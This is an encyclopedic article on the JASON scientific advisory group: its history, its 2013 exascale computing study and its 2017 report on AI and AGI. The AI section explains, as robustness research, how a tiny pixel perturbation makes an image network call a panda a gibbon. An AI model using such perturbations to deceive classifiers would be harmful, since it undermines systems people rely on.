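# The JASON advisory group and its studies of computing, artificial intelligence and autonomy

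## What JASON is and how it works

JASON is a panel of scientists, most of them university professors, who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for the US government. A group of physicists founded it around the start of 1960 to advise the Pentagon on nuclear weapons and missile defence. It has since taken questions from the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies, the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services, on subjects ranging from ageing plutonium to artificial intelligence. Members are called Jasons. The government pays for their work but has no say in who does it. The panel lost its first sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in 2002 because of this arrangement.

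### Origins

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In a later interview, quoted in Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, the physicist John Wheeler recalled "the sense of doom" at the time. Within about three months, the Pentagon had set up a research agency, ARPA, later renamed DARPA. The Pentagon also wanted younger physicists, because the generation that had built radar and the atomic bomb was getting older and many of its members had gone back to their universities.

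Wheeler made a first attempt in 1958 with fellow physicist Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their summer programme, Project 137, academics worked on military problems. The programme led to a proposal for a permanent defence research institute, but Wheeler and the physicist Marvin "Murph" Goldberger declined to take it on.

JASON itself grew out of a plan by a few physicists at Berkeley to start a company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Academic physicists could double their salaries by consulting on defence projects in the summer, but according to Palladium the contractors who hired them were making twice as much again. The company was meant to bypass those contractors. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist then working at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, heard about the plan and took it to Herbert York, who oversaw defence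 research and approved $250,000. In December 1959 Townes met Goldberger, Keith Brueckner, Kenneth Watson and Marvin Stern at Los Alamos, where several of them were working on nuclear rockets, and persuaded the would-be founders to become a division of IDA instead. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, puts the start a month later, in January 1960, with about 20 physicists, mostly theorists. For the next decade they did their studies for ARPA.

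ARPA named the group Project Sunrise, which the members disliked. Murph Goldberger's wife, Mildred, suggested Jason, after the Greek hero who sought the Golden Fleece. The name isn't an acronym, though the capital letters have led people to propose explanations, such as the initials of July through November, the months when the group supposedly met.

An outside organisation has always handled JASON's contracts and logistics. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an archival record, lists IDA from 1959 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute from 1973 to 1982, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation from 1983. In Aaserud (1986), *Interview of David Katcher*, the panel's first executive secretary recalled that Townes wanted the administrators to keep out of the way and serve the needs of the work, not the convenience of management. An Army contracting notice, SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent* (2013),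 describes the programme as "operated by the MITRE Corporation", which is accurate for the paperwork and meeting rooms, but a steering committee chooses the members.

### Who the members are and who picks them

The founders invited the people they most wanted to work with, who were also their friends, and about 80% accepted. By Palladium's count, seven of the first members went on to win Nobel Prizes. Recruitment still works in much the same way. People can join only if JASON's own management invites them, and they stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. *The Jasons*, Finkbeiner's history of the group, reports that of the roughly one hundred people who had been members by then, 43 had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and 11 had won Nobel Prizes.

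Sources disagree on how many members JASON has at any one time. Finkbeiner gave 30 to 40 in 2011, while a Pentagon notice of May 2026, reproduced on the contract-tracking site HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives about 70. The panel may not have doubled, though. Aftergood reported in *The Secret History of the JASONs* (2006) that the 36 members Finkbeiner interviewed for her book were roughly half of the membership, which implies a total of about 70 even then. The most likely explanation is that only some counts include the senior advisers, older members who do less of the work.

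All of them hold top-secret clearances, and some need further clearances. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), which summarises the 2026 notice, the administrator must manage clearances for compartmented intelligence and for "special access" programmes, which the government restricts to short lists of named people.

The usual defence of letting JASON choose its own members is that nobody in government can then bias a study by appointing allies or unqualified people. *JASON Abides*, published in December 2020 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group that has followed JASON for years, made this case and said the Trump administration had recently been making such appointments to the Defense Business Board. Sponsors who spoke to Finkbeiner gave a more practical reason. In one hypothetical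 example, an agency is developing a technology that turns out not to work, but its own advisory board hesitates to kill the project and recommends further research. The director suspects the board of being polite and goes to JASON, because giving it an unworkable technology is, one sponsor said, "like throwing raw meat to a lion". Finkbeiner also gave a real example, an Army plan for a rail gun, which uses electric current to fire projectiles along a pair of metal rails. The Jasons agreed that it could outshoot conventional artillery but concluded that making it small enough for a tank would take too many improbable advances. The Pentagon's research office ended the programme.

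Self-selection also has a drawback, because people tend to pick people like themselves. JASON had no women until Claire Max joined in 1983, and women were still only 10% of the membership in 2011. JASON was also slow to admit scientists from other fields. By the early 1970s DARPA had branched out into materials and computer science while its advisers were still physicists, and JASON began adding other specialists only "after some acrimony", in Finkbeiner's words. When biologists arrived in the 1990s, the panel ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 half the members came from outside physics. Self-selection protects the panel from its sponsors, but it did not by itself keep the panel's expertise up to date, and much of the pressure to do so came from the questions sponsors wanted to ask.

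Other sources of scientific advice work differently. The Pentagon chooses its other outside advisers, such as the members of the Defense Science Board, and many of them come from the defence industry. The National Academy of Sciences elects its own members, as JASON does, but it prefers unclassified work, does no research of its own and can take years over a report. MITRE's own staff work for a corporation whose only client is the government, whereas Jasons have jobs elsewhere and can risk annoying a sponsor. Jasons earned $850 a day in 2004, and Finkbeiner reckoned that they could make ten times as much consulting for industry. The most similar groups she found were small academic ones such as Britain's Blackett Group, but their sponsors set them up and help to choose their members, who usually rotate out after a few years.

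### From question to report

A study starts with a question from a sponsor, the government office that pays for it. Five to ten sponsors bring questions in a typical summer. JASON wants questions that are specific and answerable from equations and scientific first principles. It avoids policy, and its members doubt that they can do useful social science. Some negotiation over the question is normal. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who became chair in 2011, described working with sponsors "to find the right study". In 2008, for example, intelligence staff asked whether high-frequency gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that some people hoped to put to practical use, mattered for national security. The Jasons replied that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat, according to the summary in FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a list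 of the public studies. JASON occasionally sets its own question, as it did in 2020 when it studied how universities could reopen their laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Pentagon pays for JASON through an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract with MITRE, an umbrella contract under which agencies can order work up to a ceiling. Nobody does any work under the umbrella contract itself, an official explained in FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Each study gets its own task order, in effect a small contract with its own scope, though the official added that the reality is slightly more complicated. This arrangement means that an agency such as the Census Bureau doesn't have to negotiate a contract with a few dozen professors.

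JASON's contracts are small by Pentagon standards. The umbrella contract that ran from 2014 to 2019 brought MITRE $34.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*. Its successor, signed in 2021, had a ceiling of $46.98 million, and the Pentagon extended its ordering period to 27 August 2026. HigherGov's entry for that contract, *HQ003421D0010*, records one bidder, which is not very surprising, since the Pentagon had limited the competition to non-profits and federally funded research centres, and the winner needed a top-secret facility. The arrangement is vulnerable because every agency's access depends on one office renewing one contract, which that office declined to do in 2019.

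Once a task order is in place, MITRE arranges at least four meetings a year, along with the travel, secure rooms and computers. In the early days the Jasons gathered in Washington each spring for classified briefings and then decided for themselves what to study. The main work still happens over about six weeks in the summer in La Jolla, California, in offices at the defence contractor General Atomics that the members describe as grubby. Both the members and their sponsors think much of the value comes from the long arguments they have there. Getting people to stay for them is hard, a problem the panel calls the "sticking coefficient". Six weeks is a large part of an academic's summer, and some Jasons come for four days a week or skip a year.

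The members write the report, and MITRE coordinates its delivery to the sponsor. If the matter is urgent, JASON may send a short letter first. When the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy asked in 2020 how large satellite constellations would affect astronomy, JASON sent a letter report on 10 September and the full study in November.

The government largely decides whether a JASON report becomes public. According to FAS's list, about half are unclassified. In 2011 Finkbeiner put the classified share at half to three-quarters, and FAS wrote in 2020 that a majority of studies were "classified or otherwise restricted". These estimates probably differ in part because a report can be unclassified but still restricted. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study of ways to estimate crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations,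 although it contained no secrets. A 2018 report on satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, was originally unclassified but was classified after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

JASON keeps no formal record of what became of its advice, and sponsors will discuss its influence only in generalities. Outsiders judging the panel can check only the reports that agencies chose to release or that became public some other way, and there is no particular reason to think those reports are typical.

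### The electronic barrier

One early case became public through the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War leaked to the press in 1971. By 1966 the Jasons had studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and found it futile, because the North was repairing the damage as fast as the bombers inflicted it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, became interested in a physical barrier to stop men and supplies moving south along the network of paths Americans called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to Palladium's essay, which has the fullest account of what followed, the Jasons spent a summer in Santa Barbara reading about historical barriers, prisoner interrogations and French colonial documents going back to the 1890s. Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb, listed more than 30 ways to defeat a physical barrier, and the group dropped the idea.

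The Jasons proposed a barrier of sensors instead. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers along the trails and place acoustic detectors in the trees. When someone stepped on a noisemaker, a detector would pick up the sound and signal an aircraft circling overhead, which would relay the signal to a central computer. The computer's operators would work out the position, judge whether an enemy force had made the noise and call in an air strike. The estimated cost was up to $1 billion. McNamara flew to Cape Cod to discuss the plan and approved it despite the military's doubts. He moved faster than the Jasons wanted, because they thought the system needed more study.

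They were right about that. The sensors used in the field were unreliable, and the Air Force resented taking targets from a computer operator. The sensors did better at Khe Sanh, in a role nobody had designed them for. When North Vietnamese troops surrounded some 5,000 Marines there in January 1968, the Marines used sensor data to predict where attackers would assemble and shelled those places. One Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties would otherwise have been twice as high. Even if that estimate is sound, success in defending a fixed base is weak evidence of whether sensors could close a trail.

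Freeman Dyson, the best known of the early Jasons, objected that a separate group called JASON East, not JASON, had done this work. His objection is hard to reconcile with the account of a Santa Barbara summer and Garwin's part in it. But McNamara's meeting took place on the opposite coast, so there may well have been two groups. If so, JASON would bear less of the responsibility, but still some.

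Dyson and three other Jasons wrote a report on tactical nuclear weapons in March 1967. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, they began it after war games had suggested that such weapons might help and a senior officer had mused about tossing in "a nuke" from time to time. They concluded that the weapons would be of little use against dispersed forces and disastrous if the other side replied in kind. Seymour Deitchman, a consultant at IDA, said that as far as he knew the talk of using them stopped after the report, though Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that its conclusions were largely what they had expected.

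None of this helped the members once the public knew about the barrier. Somebody set fire to one Jason's garage, and somebody else painted "war criminal" on the street outside another's house. At Columbia, 49 faculty members signed a petition telling Jasons to leave either the panel or the university. Physicists were more divided. The activist group Science for the People reported that almost all of the sixty or so scientists at one largely European meeting signed a statement that condemned colleagues who had worked on the war and named JASON. At a big physics conference in the United States, the same statement got 21 signatures from more than 700 people. Still, some Jasons quietly resigned. Others moved towards unclassified civilian work, and in 1977 the panel began studying climate models for the new Department of Energy, which became one of its main sponsors.

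## The 2013 exascale study and JASON's other work on computer hardware

In 2012 the Department of Energy hoped to have an exascale computer, one that could do 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, by about 2020. The fastest machines had reached 10^12 operations a second in 1997 and 10^15, or petascale, in 2008, so the department was planning another thousandfold increase in about the same time. Its Office of Science and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, asked JASON to examine the technical obstacles. JASON reported its findings in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013).

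The sponsors wanted to know how well scientific programs would run on such a machine, and how to design programming tools that could keep up with changing hardware. They also asked how it would affect the economy and national security if the department failed to carry out the plan. This question was risky because both offices were promoting the project, and the panel might conclude that failure would have no effect on either.

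### Why weapons work needs large simulations

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Its warheads age and engineers replace parts of them, so weapons scientists need another way to judge whether they would work. According to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Report of the Task Force on Next Generation High Performance Computing* (2014), the government started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative in the early 1990s because simulation had to replace physical tests. Scientists use the simulations alongside old test data and laboratory experiments.

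A typical simulation divides an object into small cells and calculates how quantities such as density, velocity and energy change in each cell over a very short time step, then repeats the calculation for the next step. Smaller cells give more detail but need more computation. Halving their width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and also requires halving the time step, so the work increases by a factor of 16. In general, the work grows as the fourth power of the resolution. JASON used this rule to show how little a faster computer would help with some problems, but made a mistake in the worked example. It gave a factor of 10^4 for detail 100 times finer, when the correct figure is 100^4, or 10^8. A job that the panel thought would need ten exascale machines would therefore need 100,000.

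### The projected machine and its obstacles

Chip makers had stopped raising clock speeds around 2004 because faster chips were getting too hot to cool with air. A faster supercomputer therefore needed more processors working at once. JASON's projected machine had a million nodes, each in effect a separate computer with about 1,000 processor cores. A program would have to split its work into a billion parallel threads, compared with about 225,000 on a petascale machine.

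The department had set a power limit of about 20 megawatts. According to *Frontier* (2023), a technical paper on the machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory eventually installed, this came from a rule of thumb. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which is $20 million a year, and a megawatt cost about $1 million a year. At 20 megawatts the electricity would cost no more than the computer. The limit leaves 20 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, for each operation:

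10^18 operations per second × 20 × 10^-12 joules per operation = 20 × 10^6 joules per second = 20 megawatts

On an exascale machine, each extra picojoule per operation adds a megawatt. IBM's new Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did 16 × 10^15 operations a second on about 8 megawatts, or 500 picojoules per operation. (JASON wrote that an exascale version would draw 400 megawatts, but its own figures give 500 megawatts.) A 2008 study for DARPA found that several designs for 2015 would need between 68 and 155 picojoules per operation. JASON thought that study's observations about the technology all still held.

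Fetching data from memory was a bigger problem than arithmetic. JASON expected the energy for one operation on 64-bit numbers to fall from 25 picojoules to 4 by 2020, and the energy to fetch a 64-bit number from main memory to fall from about 1,200 picojoules to 320. A machine that fetched one number for every operation would then draw 320 megawatts, 16 times the limit. Programs can avoid many of these fetches by reusing numbers already copied into a cache, a small fast memory on the processor chip. But measurements of programs at Sandia National Laboratories suggested that they needed 3 to 5 bytes from main memory for every operation. At 40 picojoules a byte, that would take 120 to 200 megawatts.

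Memory was also expensive. Designers had once provided a byte of memory for each operation per second, which at exascale means an exabyte, or 10^18 bytes. JASON expected that much memory to cost about $1 billion in 2020, while the department usually spent $100–200 million on a whole machine. JASON thought 50 petabytes, a twentieth of an exabyte, was more realistic.

Even with unlimited electricity, memory would be too slow to keep the processors busy. In JASON's example, a typical 2012 processor could do 100 billion operations a second but read only 20 billion bytes, so a program had to do five operations on each byte to run at full speed. The department's programs rarely did more than one. A program that did one operation for every two bytes would reach 10% of the processor's top speed. Processor speed was doubling every 18 months and memory bandwidth only every three years. At those rates,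 the same program would reach 1.5% by 2020. Unless the hardware improved, JASON expected weapons programs to run at a few times 10^15 operations a second at best, well under 1% of the headline speed.

A computer with more parts also fails more often. JASON based its estimates on a petascale computer that ran for 64 hours between failures. An exascale machine would have 16 times as many processors and 64 times as many memory modules, so it would fail every four hours if processors caused all the failures, or every hour if memory did. The report's summary gives "tens of minutes", a shorter time than either calculation. Programs usually save their state to disk so that they can recover from failures, but this doesn't work if saving takes longer than the machine stays up, so JASON suggested putting fast solid-state storage on each node. It also said that cosmic rays probably cause many of the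 temporary errors, and that moving a computer from Albuquerque to Miami would cut such errors by about a third.

Programmers were writing instructions for every message between processors by hand, and JASON doubted that this could continue with a billion threads. It wanted more work on specialised languages, in which a physicist describes the problem and the compiler deals with the hardware. Programs written in one such language, Liszt, typically ran within about 10% of the speed of hand-tuned code, but JASON wasn't sure that the language would stay simple in a full-scale simulation.

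### The advice, and what other advisers thought

JASON concluded that the department could probably build an exascale machine that used no more than 20 megawatts in six to ten years, but that many of the department's programs might run badly on it. Some would run well, such as a global climate model with cells 1 kilometre across, which would need only about 10 petabytes of memory and could make good use of the speed. But a full simulation of the turbulence in a gas turbine would need about 150 petabytes, even without the chemistry of burning fuel.

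The panel therefore advised the department not to aim for exascale by 2020. It recommended research on memory, energy and reliability, and a series of smaller machines that could sustain 1, 10 and eventually 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) on real programs while using no more than 5 megawatts. It wanted software tools to get as much money as hardware. It also criticised the centres where government scientists and chip makers were supposed to design machines together. The companies guarded their designs and seemed to see the centres mainly as a way to teach scientists to adapt their software to the companies' products.

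JASON answered the sponsors' riskiest question by saying it did not foresee "significant national security impacts" from failing to carry out the plan by 2020. Weapons work would need more computing power, up to exascale and probably beyond, but nothing in particular depended on having it by then, because the laboratories also had test data and experiments. The detailed discussion is in a classified appendix, so outsiders can't check it properly.

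Other advisers agreed with JASON about the engineering but wanted to move faster. *Top Ten Exascale Research Challenges* (Lucas, Ang and colleagues, 2014) listed much the same obstacles, but called exascale critical to the department's mission and warned that the United States could fall behind its competitors. Six months later the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board recommended spending an extra $3 billion over ten years to reach 1–10 × 10^18 operations a second by the mid-2020s. It wanted memory in the exabyte range, about 20 times what JASON had thought realistic. In 2015 a third group backed a plan to deploy exascale machines by 2023, according to *DOE Exascale Plan Gets Support with Caveats* (Russell, 2015). The group advised the department to treat specific energy targets as aspirations, and its chair, Dan Reed, worried that people would judge success by them.

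The advisers' affiliations probably contributed to the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues included people from IBM, Intel, NVIDIA and Micron, which could hope to sell parts for the machine, and from laboratories that could hope to run it. The department had also asked them how to reach exascale, whereas it had asked JASON what would happen without it. The department kept its exascale goal, but by 2015 the target date had slipped from about 2020 to 2023.

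### What happened

In June 2022, Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first machine to pass one exaflop (10^18 operations a second) on the list kept by TOP500 (2022), which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. It reached 1.102 exaflops on 21.1 megawatts, or 19 picojoules per operation. That was just inside a target that none of the designs in the 2008 study had come near, and the date was within JASON's six to ten years. Frontier may not have been the first in the world, since Data Center Frontier's *The Exascale Era Begins, as Frontier Breaks Supercomputing Barrier* mentions reports of two Chinese exascale systems whose operators had not submitted results.

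NNSA's own machine, El Capitan at Livermore, joined the list in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflops. The efficiency figure in GIXtools' *El Capitan bumps Frontier to claim world’s fastest supercomputer title* implies that it drew about 29.6 megawatts.

TOP500 (2026) published its newest list on 16 November, with the same top ten as in June. Five machines are exascale, including the Chinese machine LineShine, which ranks first. The table uses the June figures from TOP500 (2026). Its last column shows results on a second test, HPCG, from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). HPCG is closer to the data-heavy work that worried JASON.

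| Machine | Country | Exaflops | Megawatts | Picojoules per operation | HPCG speed as a share of headline speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 0.6% |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 | no result |

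All but Aurora meet the target of 20 picojoules. The HPCG results are close to JASON's forecast that a typical program would reach 1.5% of top speed. HPCG isn't a weapons program, and weapons scientists may have rewritten their own code to do better, but the warning about memory looks sound. Japan's Fugaku has a third of Frontier's headline speed but beats it on HPCG, so a machine can do well at this kind of work without being exascale. JASON's alternative of smaller, better-balanced machines was also hard to achieve. If El Capitan draws as much power on HPCG as on the main test, it delivers about 3 petaflops for every 5 megawatts. JASON had hoped for 1 petaflop, or perhaps 10, at that power by 2020.

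The panel also got much of the design right. It had expected machines that combined different kinds of processor to be the most efficient, and Frontier does most of its computing on graphics processors. It had suggested adding a layer of fast stacked memory, and Frontier has both that and solid-state drives on every node. The figures in *Frontier* imply about 9,400 nodes, not a million, because each one is so powerful. They also imply about 5 petabytes of ordinary memory. The fast memory roughly doubles this, but the total is still far below the 50 petabytes that JASON had thought realistic. JASON was furthest off on storage. It worried about powering a 100-exabyte file system, while Frontier's main disks hold less than one exabyte.

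The judgement about national security is harder to assess. The weapons laboratories had no exascale machine until about four years after 2020, and no resulting problem with the warheads has become public. Much about the stockpile is secret, so this is only weak evidence. JASON also thought that the United States could keep its lead in supercomputing without reaching exascale by 2020. The country now has three of the five exascale machines on the list but not the fastest, which gives some support to both JASON and the advisers who worried about competitors.

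### Earlier bets on hardware

The exascale report was mostly about conventional silicon chips, but for about 30 years JASON had also been looking at possible replacements. FAS's list of public studies gives the subjects of the earlier ones, but includes a conclusion for only one of them, from 2012.

In the summer of 1983 a few JASON members surveyed reversible logic, and their report came out in January 1984. Erasing one bit of information must release a small amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A reversible circuit never erases anything, so in principle it could use less. In practice this limit has not constrained computers. An operation that takes twenty picojoules uses about seven billion times as much energy as erasing one bit requires, and even if it erases thousands of bits, it still uses roughly a million times the minimum. The exascale machines all use ordinary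 logic, which erases bits constantly.

Two reports from 1996 covered other alternatives. The July report assessed quantum computing. The field had attracted attention because the mathematician Peter Shor had found a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers, and common encryption systems depend on factoring being hard. In 2014 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board still thought quantum computing was too immature to affect the department's next generation of machines, though worth long-term investment.

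The December report, *Advanced Computing*, looked 20 years ahead at computer architecture and two replacements for ordinary transistors: superconducting circuits, and "single electron" logic, which controls the movement of individual electrons. By 2016 neither had displaced silicon in the fastest machines. JASON later attributed most of the thousandfold gain between 1997 and 2008 to better conventional microprocessors.

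Other JASON studies dealt with how the government wanted to use its computers. In 1992 JASON reviewed a Department of Energy programme to move climate models onto massively parallel machines. The programme aimed to make computing 10,000 times faster. The best machines of 1993 could do tens of billions of operations a second, so the goal amounted to hundreds of trillions, which the fastest computers had passed by 2008. In 2003 JASON studied how much computing the weapons simulation programme needed. Five years later that programme had a petascale machine, and by 2012 NNSA was asking about machines 1,000 times faster.

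The 2012 study whose conclusions are known was about superconducting computers. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and "single flux quantum" circuits use this to represent bits as tiny magnetic pulses. Their switches need very little energy, but the circuits work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and keeping them that cold takes a lot of power. JASON advised against trying to build a petascale superconducting processor. According to the summary in FAS's list, it thought the technology was unlikely to beat standard silicon on speed or energy within a decade. Frontier reached exascale in 2022, a decade later, and the ten fastest supercomputers in that June's ranking all used silicon.

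If JASON's advice discouraged funding, it could have helped make its own prediction come true, but the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board also judged superconducting computers immature in 2014. The prediction was also fairly safe. Lucas and colleagues observed that exotic technologies almost always take longer and cost more to leave the laboratory than people first expect, so a panel that doubted every new device would usually be right over ten years. The exascale forecast was harder to make because JASON had to predict both that silicon would reach the target and that many programs would benefit little.

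## The 2017 report on artificial intelligence and AGI

By 2016 computers could identify objects in photographs, transcribe speech and beat a champion at the board game Go. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering asked JASON what had caused this progress and whether it was leading to machines with general, human-like intelligence. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

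By artificial general intelligence (AGI), JASON meant research into machines that could perform any task a human might do. The sponsor seems to have been keener on it than the panel. Officials wrote in their request that existing robots worked poorly outside narrow, structured settings, and that the Pentagon had to develop the science of general intelligence. They asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs, and JASON replied, "Generally speaking, no." They also asked whether machines could reason and plan in uncertain, open settings. JASON answered that deep learning worked in some of them, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. In response to other questions, JASON said that scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to design systems that people would trust, and that methods for verifying that AI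 systems would do what people wanted were immature.

JASON heard from 17 people over three days. All the briefings were unclassified and none covered the Pentagon's development programmes, so the panel could judge the research but not the weapons. It described the briefers as largely academic, though it listed nine from universities, seven from government and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. This mix was odd because JASON also found that cutting-edge research increasingly needed the data and processors of large organisations. Nobody came from DeepMind or OpenAI, the two best-known laboratories trying to reach AGI through deep learning.

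### Deep learning and its "dogma"

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes the total through a function that isn't a straight line. A common choice replaces negative totals with zero:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = max(0, z)

Without the second step, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single linear operation. The networks of the 1960s had this weakness and couldn't even learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

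Training starts with random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, E. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The computer repeats this for the whole set of examples, typically dozens of times.

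Researchers had these methods by the 1980s. JASON attributed the delay of more than 20 years that followed to a lack of large sets of labelled examples and fast enough hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) solved the hardware problem because training a network, like drawing images on a screen, is mostly matrix arithmetic. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet competition for recognising images, and the rest of the field soon adopted the same approach.

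JASON was impressed by the progress in AI but overstated it in one place. It wrote that the error rate for captioning images had fallen from 25% to about 3%, compared with 5% for people. Those figures match the ImageNet results, where a program only has to choose labels for a picture, which is easier than writing a caption.

JASON also thought the field had acquired a "dogma" with four beliefs:

- Use large, deep networks, even without knowing why they suit the problem.
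- Feed in plain lists of numbers, not structured data.
- Learn everything from huge data sets. A believer designing an autopilot would leave out the laws of aerodynamics and let the network discover them.
- Accept an approximate answer that works, and don't worry about how.

JASON expected the dogma to lose influence and networks to become components of hybrid systems. The Go program AlphaGo already combined networks with a search through possible moves. The panel also liked models with built-in knowledge, which need less data. One of them, NET-VISA, encoded what natural earthquakes look like to help detect secret nuclear tests, and its developers predicted that it would miss about 60% fewer tests than the existing system. The hybrid forecast was partly right, since AI programs now often use search engines and other tools. But the networks at the centre of those programs are very large and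 learn from very large amounts of data, much as they would under the dogma.

### Hardware for neural networks

JASON estimated that training a network took 10^18 to 10^21 operations, or between a day and three years on one GPU. Researchers therefore chose networks that 8 to 16 GPUs could train within two weeks. Doubling the size of both the network and the training set would quadruple the work. GPUs were much faster than ordinary processors. An 18-core processor could train AlexNet on 100 images a second, while a single GPU could handle 2,938 and a cluster of eight could handle 19,053.

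Accelerators, chips designed only for neural networks, were expected to use less energy, but they were limited by the memory problem that JASON had described in its exascale study. DianNao, a Chinese and French chip, could do about a trillion operations per joule, not counting the energy used by memory. Fetching a number from outside the chip took 320 times as much energy as using it, so with memory included DianNao did only 42 billion operations per joule, fewer than a GPU. Its successor kept the data on the chip and reached 350 billion. Another design saved energy by skipping multiplications by zero. If a tenth of the weights and three-tenths of the inputs are not zero, only about one multiplication in 30 is necessary.

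JASON also covered "attention networks", in which a small network finds the interesting parts of an image and a larger one examines only those. Today's language models use a largely unrelated mechanism, also called attention, which researchers introduced later in 2017 as part of the transformer. It calculates how much each word in a text should draw on the others.

### The "ilities"

JASON's main technical concern was the "ilities", the engineers' term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack. It used a framework from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who had argued in 1990 that engineering fields develop in three stages. A field starts as a craft practiced by talented amateurs and virtuosos. It becomes commercial when skilled workers make products using procedures they have found through trial and error. It becomes professional engineering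 only when it has a science behind it. Compiler writing had gone through all three stages. JASON placed AI early in the commercial stage and doubted that deep learning could easily reach the professional stage.

Engineers can use the usual methods to check the code that runs a neural network, but its millions or billions of weights are harder to check. The weights depend on the training examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job may agree on ordinary cases and disagree on rare ones, and nobody can find out where by reading the weights.

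Testing can't make up for this, because there are too many possible inputs to try. There are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, possible images of 100 by 100 pixels in which each pixel is either black or white. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

A program can be proved correct even when it has too many possible inputs to test. One that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128, but engineers can read its code and prove that it works. Most of the 10^3,010 images look like static, which a camera would hardly ever produce, but the problem is that nobody can specify which images it would produce. JASON pictured each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the image, so a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs three million dimensions. Pictures of animals occupy tiny, intricate slices of that space.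 A network has to approximate the boundaries between them from examples, and people's intuitions about shapes in two or three dimensions are a poor guide to where it will go wrong.

One of JASON's examples was a picture that a network identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers worked out which way to change each pixel to make the network more likely to be wrong, and added this pattern at a strength of 0.007. The picture still looked like a panda, but the network called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The formula for a neuron helps to explain why. Changing every input by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises z, increases z by

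ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With three million inputs and an ε of 0.007, changes that are each too small to see add up to an increase of 21,000 times the average size of a weight.

JASON concluded that a network would always misclassify some pockets of the space. The single panda example can't establish that this always happens, and researchers can now prove that certain networks have no such pockets near particular images. Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition for programs that attempt such proofs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each test consists of a network, a time limit and a property, for example that no small change to a given picture's pixels will alter its label. A program earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses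 150 for a wrong answer.

The networks in the competition are mostly small. One for preventing aircraft collisions has five inputs and 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). Another test uses transformers cut down to fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million and was already in JASON's 2017 table of image networks. Kaulen and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

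Language models are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), which also warns that methods of proof have difficulty with large networks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same assessment, but predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even then, buyers may not get the proof they want. A proof can establish that small changes to a picture of a panda won't alter its label, but not that the network recognises pandas, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a panda.

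JASON's warning is still relevant. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that even the most capable models are not safe to use unsupervised where a failure could hurt people. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. JASON had suggested a similar design, in which other components supervise the neural network.

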